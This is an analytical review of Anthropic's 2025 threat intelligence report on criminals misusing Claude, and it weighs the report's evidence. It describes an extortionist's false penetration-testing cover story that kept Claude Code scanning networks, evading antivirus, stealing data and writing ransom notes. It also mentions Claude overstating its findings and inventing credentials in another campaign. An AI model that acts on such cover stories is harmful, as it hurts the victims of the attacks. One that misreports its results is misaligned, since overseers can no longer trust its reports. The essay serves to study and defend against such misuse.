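# Anthropic's August 2025 Threat Intelligence Report on Criminal Misuse of Claude

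## What the report is and what kind of evidence it offers

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes ten cases in which criminals and state-linked groups misused or tried to misuse Claude, the company's family of AI models. Anthropic released it on 27 August 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Warns of ‘Sophisticated’ Cybercrime Via Claude LLM*. Alex Moix, Ken Lebedev and Jacob Klein wrote the report. Klein is Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, according to his RSA Conference speaker profile, *Jacob Klein*. His team looks for people who use Claude to do harm, bans their accounts and passes what it learns to the colleagues who build the company's safeguards.

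The August report is the second in a series that began with Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), dated March and posted on 23 April. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) followed in November and covers a single Chinese state-sponsored operation. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

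### Ten cases and four claims

The first and longest case involves data extortion, in which an intruder steals an organisation's data and demands payment not to publish it, with or without encrypting its files. The intruder in this case used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands on a computer as well as write code. Anthropic uses the term "vibe hacking" for using a coding agent to carry out operations on victims' networks. The term echoes "vibe coding", which means writing software by describing it in plain language and paying little attention to the code.

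Another case concerns ransomware-as-a-service, in which someone sells or rents file-encrypting malware to other criminals, who carry out the attacks. Anthropic gave the ransomware seller and the extortionist each a GTG number. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's internal label for an actor it has seen abusing AI. The label doesn't indicate who the person is or whether the police know of them.

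| Case | How Anthropic came upon it |
|---|---|
| Data extortion with Claude Code (GTG-2002) | Ad hoc threat hunting |
| North Korean IT workers in remote jobs under false identities | Public reporting and private intelligence sharing |
| UK-based ransomware seller (GTG-5004) | No route given |
| Chinese actor targeting Vietnamese infrastructure | Ad hoc threat hunting |
| North Korean "Contagious Interview" malware campaign | Automated account screening |
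| Russian-speaking malware developer | Clio, an analysis tool |
| Profiling of victims from data that malware had stolen | No route given |
| Store for stolen credit cards | No route given |
| Telegram bot for romance scams | An outside researcher's tip |
| Synthetic identity service | No route given |

Anthropic opens the report with four general claims:

- AI agents now carry out parts of cyberattacks themselves, where earlier models only gave advice.
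- AI lowers the skill barrier. People with few technical skills have used it for work, such as developing ransomware, that would once have taken years of training.
- Criminals use AI throughout their operations, from profiling victims to automated service delivery, and some of these operations affect tens of thousands of users.
- AI serves every stage of fraud, including the analysis of stolen data, the theft of card details and the creation of false identities.

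Most of the report describes how criminals use AI, which Anthropic is well placed to observe because it runs Claude. The claim that AI lowers the skill needed for serious attacks is harder to establish, because it compares what people did with Claude to what they could have done without it, which Anthropic could not observe. This is also the most consequential claim, since it would mean that more people can now mount a serious attack, not just that existing criminals have a more convenient tool.

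The Threat Intelligence Report adds that the cases probably reflect how people misuse all the leading AI models. Anthropic had no records from other companies, so this is an extrapolation, but a plausible one, since criminals can easily switch between chatbots.

### How the cases came to light

Anthropic found the extortionist and the Chinese actor through ad hoc threat hunting, in which investigators searched for misuse outside the routine screening. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), which Anthropic published two weeks before the report, lists some of the company's methods. Investigators compare unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical use, check outside threat data against internal systems, and watch hacker forums and messaging platforms. Anthropic does not specify which of these methods led to either actor.

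The routine screening relies largely on classifiers, which are versions of Claude that Anthropic has prompted or trained to flag one type of violation each during a conversation. The Chinese actor used Claude over a nine-month campaign before an investigator's search found the activity. The classifiers in use at the time apparently missed it or flagged too little of it to prompt a ban.

Anthropic's first leads on the North Korean IT workers came from outside the company. It found some of the accounts through public reporting and more through private exchanges with other organisations' threat researchers. In such exchanges, researchers often share indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a file fingerprint or a server address, that defenders can use to look for the same attacker in their own systems.

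Anthropic found the Russian-speaking malware developer through Clio, a tool it built to learn what people use Claude for without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain the procedure in *Clio*. An AI model extracts a few attributes of each conversation, such as its topic. Software converts the topics into numerical vectors, so that similar topics lie close together, and groups them into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster, and an analyst browses the clusters as a kind of map.

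In a test on 19,476 artificial chats with known topics, Clio identified the right category 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. To protect privacy, it normally discards any cluster that comes from only a few accounts. Anthropic turns that filter off for safety work, and a small group of authorised staff can trace a cluster to the accounts behind it.

Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single extreme example of misuse, because it detects patterns across many conversations. The malware developer probably left such a pattern by repeatedly reworking code through Claude's website, its API and Claude Code, but someone who made only one dangerous request might not have.

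One of the report's ten cases concerns "Contagious Interview", a North Korean campaign that targets software developers with fake job offers and coding tests containing malware. On 22 October 2024 the actors created four Claude accounts, using internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already linked to North Korea. Anthropic's automated systems banned two of the accounts immediately, and the actors abandoned the others. Because they never sent a prompt, everything Anthropic writes about what they wanted from Claude is inferred from the campaign's earlier behaviour.

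The romance-scam case began with an outside researcher. FrankonFraud's *How Super-AI Has Become Scammers ChatGPT* describes a Telegram channel with over 81,000 members, where a bot writes flattering messages, translates them and swaps faces in photographs. The researcher could read the scammers' requests because the channel displayed them, but could not see which AI model the bot used. The accompanying slides, FrankonFraud's *Super-AI Scammers ChatGPT* (2025), describe the bot only as one that "claims to use" Claude and ChatGPT. Anthropic could check the claim about Claude against its own systems, and its report treats the bot's use of Claude as fact.

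Anthropic doesn't say how it found the other four cases. It could plausibly have found two of them on forums, which are among the places its team watches. The ransomware seller advertised on criminal forums, and the actor who profiled victims showed off the method on another.

Cases that began with a tip or a published report are stronger evidence, because someone outside Anthropic had also seen the operation. When Anthropic's staff found an actor in their own data, readers usually have only the company's word for what happened.

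### What a company can see of its users

The report relies mainly on platform records (what an AI company can see of its users' accounts, prompts and outputs) rather than on evidence from victims or police. These records are unusually direct evidence of how criminals work, because they contain the actual requests and answers, with the time of each. Victims and police mostly see an attack after it has happened. Academics can study what criminals tell one another. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), for example, used a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. But people on forums boast, and many leave out the dull parts of their work.

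Anthropic can report that 61% of the North Korean workers' activity concerned the visible parts of websites and apps, and that about 80% of their use was consistent with holding a job. It can also compare the timing of activity in its own records with outside evidence. Samples of the Russian-speaking developer's malware appeared on VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, within two hours of Claude generating the code. Anthropic can see even more when someone uses Claude Code, because an agent that runs commands also receives their results.

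It is much harder to tell whether an attack succeeded, so Anthropic hedges. It describes the extortion campaign as "potentially affecting" at least 17 organisations and says the Chinese actor "appears to have compromised" Vietnamese telecommunications companies. In its March report, Anthropic was more direct, saying in case after case that it had not confirmed any real-world use of what the actor built.

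Even an agent's own log of a successful break-in is weak proof. In the November 2025 report, Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only what happened on Claude. It also acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings during the espionage campaign and sometimes made data up, such as by claiming to have passwords or keys that did not work. Any list of achieved objectives in such a log is Claude's own account, so confirmation has to come from the victim's side.

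The evidence about users' identities is also weak. Anthropic can guess who a user is from their language, connection details and choice of targets, so the report says only that the Chinese actor showed traits "consistent with" Chinese state hacking groups. Anthropic's current *Threat Intelligence* page promises attribution only "where the evidence allows". Some identifications also came later. The August report does not give the extortionist's nationality, although one of its exhibits mentions a request for Russian-language replies. In April 2026 Klein told a security conference that the person was a Russian cybercriminal, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mythos remains a mystery as security world faces rising threats* (2026).

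Uplift, meaning how much more an actor achieves with AI than without it, is the hardest thing to establish from platform records. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic tries to judge uplift by speed, scale and depth, but any such judgement needs a baseline of what the actor could do without AI, and the records cover only the time the actor spent with Claude. In the August 2025 report, Anthropic inferred the baseline from requests for help with elementary tasks, concluding that the people who made them could not have managed alone.

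Somebody who needs step-by-step guidance to build a basic part of a web page is very unlikely to be a trained engineer, and many such requests are better evidence than one. But people who rely on Claude may still be able to code without it. Anthropic says the Russian-speaking developer knew the inner workings of Windows well and still relied heavily on Claude to write the code, as many competent programmers now do.

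Anthropic compares Claude's help with years of training, but a criminal without Claude can also buy or copy a tool someone else made. Hughes and colleagues found that low-skill forum users got little out of AI coding tools compared with ready-made scripts. For a criminal who would otherwise have used such a script, the uplift from Claude is the difference between that script and what Claude produced, which may be small.

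### Simulated exhibits and hand-picked cases

The report includes very little of the records themselves. Its prompts, instructions to Claude Code, analysis of a hacked network and ransom note are all labelled "simulated". According to captions in Anthropic's announcement, the threat intelligence team made them for research and demonstration, and wrote the ransom note after analysing files from the real operation. This is reasonable, since a genuine note would expose the victim and genuine instructions might help another attacker.

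Readers should not treat the details of the report's sample prompts as data. The North Korean workers' prompts, for example, misspell "Manchester" and "writer", but the spelling may be Anthropic's, so it is not good evidence that the workers' English was poor. Some exhibits are real: the ransomware seller's advertisement of 17 January 2025 and other forum posts, a demonstration posted by the victim-profiling actor, and a redacted screenshot of the Telegram bot. These all come from outside Claude, and an outsider could in principle have found them too.

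Press coverage does not independently confirm the report's claims. The Hacker News (2025) summarised all ten cases from Anthropic's text, and repeated a description of the synthetic identity service that Anthropic seems to have copied by mistake from the entry on the card store. Industry statistics can also come from AI companies. TechInformed reports that Verizon's 2025 survey of data breaches credits its evidence of criminals' AI use to the AI platforms themselves.

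The ten cases are not a representative sample of misuse. The August 2025 report describes the team's work as finding sophisticated misuse, and the September 2026 report says that Anthropic's published cases "aren't typical misuse" and were included because they are notable and new. Anthropic (2025) counted 690,000 accounts banned between January and June 2025, for violations of all kinds. Neither the ten cases nor that total shows how many of the banned users were criminals, let alone how many were unskilled people doing skilled work. The later total in Anthropic (2026), 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, doesn't measure crime either, because it includes people who broke the company's rules on where Claude is available.

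Choosing striking cases makes misuse look more advanced than it usually is. The team can also write only about people it caught, which has the opposite effect, because careful criminals may avoid notice or use another company's model. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) analysed a larger set of cases, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. It was also selective, including only accounts whose activity was known in enough detail to classify.

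## The hacking and ransomware cases

Four of the ten cases concern people who used Claude to break into networks or write malware. These people differed greatly in skill, and Anthropic describes only the ransomware seller as having little skill, but it treats all four cases as signs of a single trend.

### How the extortionist used Claude Code

The extortionist, GTG-2002, ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with tools for penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's network with permission to find its weaknesses. The extortionist gave Claude Code a file of standing instructions that it could consult as it worked. According to Anthropic, the file falsely presented the work as network security testing under official support contracts. It also set out attack methods and rules for choosing between targets.

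The cover story was useful because attackers and penetration testers take many of the same steps, so a single request often looks the same from either. The ransom notes are hard to reconcile with that story, because no honest tester needs them. In the report's simulated exhibits, Claude's working summaries list extortion among the user's aims. If the real summaries did too, Claude kept working after the cover story was no longer plausible, and Anthropic does not explain why.

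Anthropic divides the operation into five phases. In the first, Claude Code looked for targets by scanning thousands of VPN endpoints, the gateways that let employees reach an organisation's internal network from outside. It also wrote scripts that sorted the results by country and technology. The extortionist apparently had no particular victims in mind and took what the scans found, which would explain why the targets ranged from emergency services to religious institutions.

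The second phase was entry. Claude Code searched networks for important machines, such as the servers that manage user accounts, and collected passwords and other credentials. During live break-ins, it also advised the extortionist on gaining higher permissions and moving between machines.

It is less clear whether the extortionist or Claude Code first broke into the networks. The August account emphasises Claude Code's scans, but one simulated exhibit refers to "supplied access details", and Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that the intrusions began with compromised VPNs. The extortionist may therefore have provided the initial access to some networks, with Claude Code taking over once inside.

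In the third phase, Claude Code worked on malware. It altered an existing tool for hiding network traffic so that Windows' built-in antivirus would not detect it, and wrote new code for the same purpose. When the first disguises failed, it supplied others. The extortionist also used it to disguise malicious programs as Microsoft's.

In the fourth phase, Claude Code stole Social Security numbers, bank details, patient information and documents covered by US arms export rules. It then pulled out thousands of individual records and organised them for sale or blackmail. An intruder often ends up with far more files than one person can read, some of them in unfamiliar languages. SentinelLABS's *LLMs & Ransomware*, a later analysis of how criminals use language models, gives the example of a Russian speaker who would not recognise the Turkish or German word for "invoice" in a file name, though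 a language model would.

In the last phase, extortion, Claude analysed victims' finances to decide how much to demand, then wrote ransom notes containing exact financial figures, employee numbers and threats based on the regulations in each victim's industry. The notes appeared when victims' machines started up and set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours, with penalties that grew over time. Claude also drew up "profit plans" that compared ways of making money from each theft, such as blackmailing the organisation, selling its data to other criminals or threatening individuals whose details were in the files. One simulated plan includes approaching a victim's major donors separately.

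Anthropic gives the range of demands as $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin in one passage, and elsewhere says that some exceeded $500,000.

### A lone criminal, but not a novice

The human extortionist contributed considerably, choosing the goal, inventing the cover story, writing down preferred methods and probably supplying some of the access. Anthropic describes the instruction file as only a guide, and says Claude still decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. But someone who can give an AI agent a detailed attack method either knows something about hacking or has found a good source to copy.

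In its announcement, Anthropic calls the extortionist a "sophisticated cybercriminal". Klein told The Verge, in remarks carried by OODA Loop's *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, that a sophisticated actor could now do alone what might once have taken a team of them. In the report, Anthropic goes beyond this claim about labour and argues that an attack's complexity no longer indicates the attacker's skill, because AI can provide "instant expertise". GTG-2002 is poor evidence for that, since by Anthropic's own description the attacker was skilled.

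SentinelLABS also sees the case as mainly about labour. Its researchers judged that a typical well-resourced ransomware group could have carried out each step, but that the automated version needed far fewer people. They relied on Anthropic's account, so their analysis doesn't confirm that the events happened, but it is still a useful opinion from people who study ransomware gangs and have no stake in how capable Claude appears.

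Klein also told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end". Three months later, Anthropic wrote that humans had "remained very much in the loop directing operations". The two statements are compatible if Klein meant that Claude worked on every phase while the extortionist directed it. The August report supports this reading because it describes Claude giving guidance during live break-ins, which implies that a person was there to receive it.

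A reader who saw only Klein's remark could easily have thought Claude ran the campaign by itself. The emphasis also suited Anthropic's point both times. In August, Anthropic used the extortion as its leading example of an AI agent carrying out attacks, and in November as the milder precedent for an espionage campaign it presented as an escalation. Anthropic estimated how much of the work Claude did in the espionage campaign, but it has published no such estimate for the extortion.

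### Seventeen organisations, in one month or three

Outside coverage described the effect on the 17 organisations with more certainty than Anthropic did. In the report, Anthropic said the operation had potentially affected at least 17 organisations, and in the announcement it said the extortionist "targeted" them. The Japan Times (2025) wrote that the scheme had "impacted" them, and OODA Loop's summary refers to "hacked parties". The difference matters because an organisation can be targeted without losing anything.

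Anthropic does not say how many of the 17 organisations lost data, but it mentions thefts from at least four: a defence contractor, a financial institution and at least two healthcare providers.

Accounts of the timing also conflict:

- In the August report, Anthropic places the 17 organisations "in just the last month".
- Gizmodo's *Chatbot’s Crime Spree Used AI to Grab Bank Details, Social Security Numbers* gives the length of the operation as over three months.
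- The Hacker News dates the thefts to July 2025.
- In November, Anthropic dated its vibe-hacking findings to June 2025.

The difference matters because the campaign was remarkable in large part for its speed. Seventeen organisations in one month is more than one every two days, while seventeen in three months is about one every five days. The slower rate is still fast for one person but less startling.

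Most of these dates would fit if the campaign lasted three months or more, affected 17 organisations in its final month, and was discovered by Anthropic in June. If Anthropic wrote the case up soon afterwards, "the last month" would mean roughly May to June, and The Hacker News may have arrived at July by counting back from the publication date. But if the thefts continued into July, a June discovery is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that it banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation. Anthropic has not published a timeline that would settle the matter.

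Gizmodo reports that it is unclear how much the hacker extorted or how many victims paid, yet calls the scheme the most profitable involving AI to date. Anthropic declined to name the victims. OODA Loop's summary attributes the attacks to a "cybercrime ring", but Klein told reporters that they appeared to be the work of one individual outside the United States. He later described the culprit as a Russian cybercriminal, which fits that account, but did not give a name.

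### The nine-month campaign against Vietnam

Over nine months, Claude wrote tools for the Chinese actor to scan Vietnamese networks and attack websites, helped crack passwords and gain higher permissions, and analysed the scan results. Anthropic describes Claude's role as adviser, programmer and analyst. Nothing in the account indicates that Claude itself operated inside these victims' networks, although it did so for the extortionist.

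Anthropic says that during the campaign the actor used Claude in 12 of the 14 tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. MITRE defines a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action, such as getting into a network, stealing passwords or keeping a foothold. Under each tactic, the catalogue lists techniques for achieving it. MITRE's current list has 15 tactics because it now has separate entries for hiding from defenders and for disabling their defences.

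The figure of 12 out of 14 tactics counts the kinds of goals Claude helped with, so it doesn't show near-total reliance on Claude. One question about passwords would count the same as months of work on stealing them. The figure also doesn't show whether any of the help worked.

Later research by Anthropic staff gives another reason not to rely on such counts. In their study of 832 banned accounts, Guru and colleagues gave each actor a risk score based on the threat the actor posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The number of techniques an actor used was only weakly correlated with the score (r = 0.27), accounting for about 7% of the variation. Several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques.

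The clearest mark of a dangerous actor was using AI to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. Only 54 of the 832 did this, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The Chinese actor used Claude to plan such movement, which is closer to this behaviour than writing a scanner, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the actor carried out the plans.

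Anthropic links the actor to Chinese state hacking because the actor worked mainly in Chinese and asked for replies in Chinese, chose targets that matched China's strategic interests in Southeast Asia, and used methods typical of Chinese state groups. The language is good evidence that the actor spoke Chinese but little evidence of who employed them. The targets are stronger evidence, since a thief looking for money would have little reason to spend nine months on Vietnamese government databases and agricultural management systems. The methods could be the strongest evidence, but Anthropic does not describe what was distinctive about them.

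The actor was also an expert, skilled in Windows, Linux, web applications and databases, so this was not a case of Claude enabling a beginner to carry out espionage.

Anthropic's two accounts of the outcome differ. In the report, Anthropic says the actor appears to have compromised major telecommunications providers, as well as the databases and agricultural systems. In the announcement published with the report, it mentions only "an attempt to compromise Vietnamese telecommunications infrastructure". The announcement may be a loose summary, but it makes a much weaker claim, and Anthropic has published no evidence from the Vietnamese side that would show which account is right. The New York Times cautiously wrote in *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) that the hackers had used Claude to "target" the providers and databases. It added that the Chinese government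 has repeatedly criticised accusations that it engages in or supports hacking.

### The ransomware seller and the malware developer

Of these four cases, GTG-5004, the ransomware seller, best supports the claim that AI lets unskilled people do skilled work. The seller was based in the UK and had been advertising on criminal forums since at least January 2025, while describing the products as being for education and research only. The ransomware sold for $400 on its own, or $800 with a console for managing victims and controlling the infected machines. A third product, priced at $1,200, was a tool for hiding other programs from antivirus software.

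The ransomware encrypted files on a victim's own drives and on shared network folders. It deleted Windows backup copies so that victims could not easily restore their files, and it included several methods of evading security software. A separate program could decrypt the files of victims who paid. Anthropic calls the malware capable, based on its own technical analysis.

Anthropic judged that the seller depended on Claude, because they seemed unable to write or fix the encryption, the evasion features or the code that manipulated Windows internals on their own. It also saw the product develop in stages as the seller kept prompting Claude. The first versions had basic encryption and evasion, later ones made analysis and recovery harder, and the most recent had advanced ways of delivering the malware and controlling it remotely.

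This is reasonable evidence, since a person who can't fix a program probably didn't understand it well. But readers have to take it on trust, because the exhibits in this case show only that someone was selling ransomware, not how they made it.

Anthropic's announcement is also more confident than its report about the seller's dependence on AI. The report calls the dependence "apparent" and "seemingly complete". The announcement first says the seller "appears to have been" dependent on AI, but then states without qualification that the person "could not implement or troubleshoot" the core components without Claude.

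Anthropic also does not date the stages of development, so readers cannot tell how much of the first product Claude had written when the seller began advertising, or whether the seller had started from someone else's code.

Even if Anthropic is right about the seller's skills, the case shows only that a person with little expertise could produce ransomware and offer it for sale. The report says the seller was "successfully marketing" the packages, and the announcement says other criminals bought them, but neither gives a number of buyers or victims or describes an attack that used the product. A forum advertisement costs almost nothing to post, and buyers on such forums have good reason to distrust an unknown seller.

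Anthropic puts both cases under the heading "no-code malware", but the Russian-speaking developer knew Windows well and understood assembly, a low-level programming language. The malware posed as Zoom or as cryptocurrency trading software, took screenshots, stole data and received commands through a Telegram bot. It also checked for signs that a security researcher was examining it.

There is more evidence that this malware left its developer's computer than there is for the seller's malware. The samples that reached VirusTotal within two hours came from Russia, the UK and Ukraine, which Anthropic takes as a sign of "potential active deployment". Victims or their security software may have submitted the files. But malware authors also upload their own work to such services to see whether antivirus programs detect it, and two hours would be quick for a victim to download a fake application,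 become suspicious and report it. Self-testing is less likely to explain all the submissions, however, because they came from three countries.

The case of the more expert developer provides better evidence of real use, and the case of the less expert seller provides better evidence of uplift, but neither provides both.

### What Anthropic did about them

Anthropic's account of its response becomes thinner from case to case.

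| Case | Accounts | Detection | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion (GTG-2002) | Banned | A classifier for this type of activity and another new detection method | Technical indicators |
| Vietnam campaign | No ban mentioned | Additional monitoring and new detection systems | Intelligence for "relevant authorities" |
| Ransomware seller (GTG-5004) | Banned | New methods for spotting malware that users upload, modify or generate | An alert to partners |
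| Russian-speaking developer | No ban mentioned | None mentioned | None mentioned |

Anthropic probably did ban the accounts in the two cases where the report doesn't mention a ban. It would be strange to publish a description of a hostile actor and leave the account open, and the report covers each of these cases in only about a page. "Additional monitoring" could conceivably mean that investigators watched the Chinese actor before acting, but Anthropic doesn't say so. Anthropic promises in the introduction to describe the steps it took to counter the abuse, but it describes none for the Russian-speaking developer.

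The two texts also differ on the extortion case. In the report, Anthropic says it "began developing" the new classifier and shared technical indicators with "key partners". In the announcement, it says it has developed the classifier and shared the indicators with "relevant authorities". Partners could include other AI companies or security firms, whereas authorities presumably means police or other government bodies, so it is unclear who received the indicators. Neither text mentions warning the 17 organisations. In the November espionage case, by contrast, Anthropic said it had notified affected organisations where appropriate.

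There appears to be no public record of an arrest or of a victim coming forward in any of the four cases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1201*, a public entry covering the extortion and the ransomware sales, lists only Anthropic's announcement and two news articles about it. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the attacks failed, because organisations that pay extortionists rarely say so publicly. Some of the 17 organisations may have disclosed a breach without knowing that the intruder had used Claude.

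## The false employees and the fraud services

North Korea has placed thousands of people in remote technology jobs under false identities, and their pay goes to the regime in breach of international sanctions. Outsiders know far more about this scheme than about any of the hacking cases. US prosecutors have convicted several people who helped it, and security companies have tracked the workers for years.

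### A scheme older than chatbots

Microsoft's *Jasper Sleet*, published in June 2025 and named after the company's label for these workers, explains how the scheme works. A worker steals, rents or invents an identity, builds matching online profiles and applies for jobs, often through a staffing agency. Once hired, the worker has the employer send a laptop to a paid helper in the country where the worker claims to live. The helper connects the laptop to the internet and installs remote-access software, so the worker can use the laptop from China or Russia while appearing to be at the helper's address. Some helpers also lend their bank accounts or attend meetings in the worker's place.

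A home that hosts such laptops is called a laptop farm. According to the Justice Department, a man named Knoot ran one in Nashville from about July 2022 to August 2023, so it opened a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Other farms were much bigger. Fortune (2025) reports that the case of a helper named Chapman was one of the largest of its kind that the department had charged. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a third case, which involved more than 100 US companies, the stolen identities of at least 80 people and over $5 million in revenue.

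Microsoft also cites a US government finding that more than 300 US companies, including several in the Fortune 500, unknowingly employed these workers between 2020 and 2022. North Korea therefore didn't need chatbots to get people into large American companies, but Anthropic argues that AI lets it do so with people who have much less training.

### What the workers used Claude for

Anthropic divides the scheme into four stages. In the first, workers used Claude to invent a persona, with a career history, a portfolio of past projects and enough cultural knowledge to seem authentic. In the second, they used it to tailor CVs and cover letters, prepare interview answers and get help during live coding tests. In the third, once employed, they used it to write code, message colleagues and respond to feedback. The fourth stage is earning revenue for the regime, and Anthropic describes no separate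 use of Claude in that stage.

Anthropic divides the workers' activity into frontend development, meaning work on the visible parts of websites and apps (61%), programming and scripting (26%), interview preparation (10%) and backend development, meaning work on servers (3%). These shares add up to 100%, which leaves no category for inventing personas or writing to colleagues, although Anthropic describes both at length. It may have counted those requests under other headings or left them out. It also doesn't say whether the percentages refer to conversations, messages or something else.

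Programming of all kinds accounted for 90% of the activity. Anthropic also estimates that about 80% of use was consistent with holding a job. If both figures are percentages of the same total, at least 10% of the activity was programming for some other purpose, such as portfolios or hiring tests.

Anthropic does not say how many workers, accounts or employers were involved, referring only to "a large number of accounts". According to Tom's Hardware, the security firm CrowdStrike investigated more than 320 cases in 12 months in which North Koreans had obtained jobs as remote software developers. The number who used Claude is unknown.

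The two most striking facts in Anthropic's account of the scheme come from other sources. The first is that the workers held jobs at Fortune 500 companies, which the August report attributes to public reporting. The announcement drops that attribution and presents the finding as Anthropic's own. The claim is plausible. In The Week's *The Hermit Kingdom's laptop warriors*, Charles Carmakal of the Google-owned security firm Mandiant says that "nearly every" Fortune 500 security chief he has spoken to admits hiring at least one such worker. But that doesn't show that those workers used Claude.

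Anthropic, citing the FBI, says the false employees bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The US Treasury later put the total for 2024 at nearly $800 million, according to Baker McKenzie. Anthropic adds that AI "multiplies this impact" by letting each worker hold several jobs at once, but neither figure separates income that depended on AI from income the workers would have earned without it.

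### Could they do the work without AI?

Anthropic claims that the workers can't write code, fix faults or communicate professionally without Claude. It calls this dependence "apparent" in one place and "complete" in another. North Korea used to train its remote workers for years at elite universities, and the August report says this "likely" limited how many it could deploy. But in the announcement, Anthropic states as fact that training was a major bottleneck and that AI has eliminated it.

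Heavy use of Claude would not be enough to show this, since a good programmer with three jobs would also have good reason to delegate. The content of the workers' questions is more informative than how often they asked, but people tend to ask about what they don't know, so a list of anyone's questions will make them look less capable than they are.

Some of the simulated prompts suggest missing technical knowledge. One asks the meaning of a database address in a standard format, which an experienced backend developer would recognise. Another asks how to check whether the programming language Go is installed, which people usually learn when they first use it. A prompt asking how to set up Kafka, a system for passing data between programs, on Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, is weaker evidence because experienced engineers look that up too. Questions about what an emoticon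 or a remark about a picnic means show unfamiliarity with English and online culture, but don't indicate whether someone can program.

Anthropic's best evidence is its statement that workers needed step-by-step guidance to build basic frontend components, since most of their work was frontend. But none of the sample prompts shows such an exchange, and Anthropic doesn't say how many workers needed this help. Its similar inference about the ransomware seller GTG-5004 concerned one person rather than a whole workforce.

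Treating each account as one person is also risky, because the person who asked an elementary question may not be the one who passed the interview. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), issued jointly with other governments, warns that workers often operate in teams and that the person an employer deals with may change with the time of day.

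Governments and security companies generally describe the workers as skilled. Microsoft called them "highly skilled" two months before Anthropic's report, and said some employers had counted them among their most talented staff. On the day the report came out, the United States, Japan and South Korea said in a joint statement, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), that the workers were exploiting demand for "advanced IT skills". Almost a year later, the FBI alert said that they "often possess high-level skills". These accounts are hard to reconcile with a workforce that depends completely on AI, although official descriptions can be slow to change and "often" allows for many weak programmers.

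The most direct support for Anthropic's account comes from two researchers, Eldritch and García, who hired suspected North Korean workers themselves. In *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2* (August 2026), they describe how they set up a fake cryptocurrency company, hired three developers and gave them virtual desktops that recorded everything they did. The developers searched the web for how to build a common type of blockchain program, relied on ChatGPT to fix problems and produced faulty code. At one point they made the beginner's mistake of pasting a website's address into a box meant for a cryptocurrency wallet address.

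Three developers are a tiny sample, though, and the researchers deliberately made their work harder with network failures, a disappearing cursor and endless CAPTCHA tests. The developers may also not have been trying hard, since their recruiter apparently saw the company as a target for theft. The claim that the three were North Korean also rests on the researchers' own judgement.

*Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation*, by the investigations company Nisos, suggests that volume can make up for a lack of skill. Nisos spent months observing a group of 22 workers by using one of them as an unwitting source. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the group sent more than 170,000 job applications and received 76 offers, or about one for every 2,200 applications. During video interviews, workers read ChatGPT's answers from a transparent window on their screens.

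Nisos reports that 13% of applications led to an interview. If so, the group received about one offer for every 290 interviews, a poor record even with ChatGPT's help. Some interviewers may have rejected applicants over doubts about their identity rather than their ability. Some workers passed the job to a third party after being hired, so even someone who couldn't code and didn't use AI could keep a programming job.

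Microsoft's researchers also identify a different bottleneck from Anthropic's. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI as Tradecraft* (2026), they say that AI has removed one limit on the scheme, which was how quickly workers could create believable personas. This would help trained programmers as much as untrained ones, so a growing number of North Korean applicants wouldn't show that North Korea no longer needed to train them.

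The scheme has spread to new countries. Collier (2025), in *DPRK IT Workers Expanding in Scope and Scale*, reported for Google that North Korean IT workers had become more active in Europe. According to Anvilogic, Google attributed the shift partly to greater awareness and enforcement in the United States.

Microsoft (2026) makes a more modest claim, which fits most of this evidence, that AI helps the workers meet employers' expectations "even in unfamiliar domains". That could mean a weak programmer getting by, or a competent one taking jobs outside their specialty. Anthropic probably did see weak programmers getting by, but it has not shown that they were typical.

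Anthropic banned the accounts and improved its tools for collecting indicators of compromise and matching them against activity on Claude. It also shared its findings with the authorities.

### The accounts that never sent a prompt

In the Contagious Interview campaign, North Koreans pose as employers instead. They never sent Claude a prompt, because automatic bans on two of their four accounts led them to abandon the other two.

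Automated checks of this kind can stop people before they do anything, but only if they reuse internet addresses or domains that investigators already know. The remote workers used Claude extensively before Anthropic banned them. Anthropic responded by improving how it matches known indicators, which should make early bans more likely.

Anthropic suggests the actors may have wanted Claude's help to improve malware, write fake coding tests and lure developers on LinkedIn and GitHub. These guesses are sensible but rely partly on hindsight, because Anthropic includes OtterCookie in the malware the actors might have wanted to improve and also lists it among the variants the campaign has developed since.

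Anthropic calls the case a successful prevention, which is true in the narrow sense that those four accounts did no harm. But the campaign continued, and by August 2025 it had compromised more than 140 victims worldwide, according to outside research that Anthropic cites. Microsoft later found signs of AI assistance in OtterCookie's code, including tick and cross emojis and chatty comments explaining what the program was doing, but doesn't identify the AI model. Losing the accounts probably did little to hinder the group if it could get similar help elsewhere.

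### Four cases of AI-assisted fraud

The last four cases concern fraud, and Anthropic gives each about a page. It presents them as parts of an "end-to-end fraud supply chain" that runs from stolen data to profit. They do involve different stages of fraud, but the report gives no evidence that the four actors knew or traded with one another.

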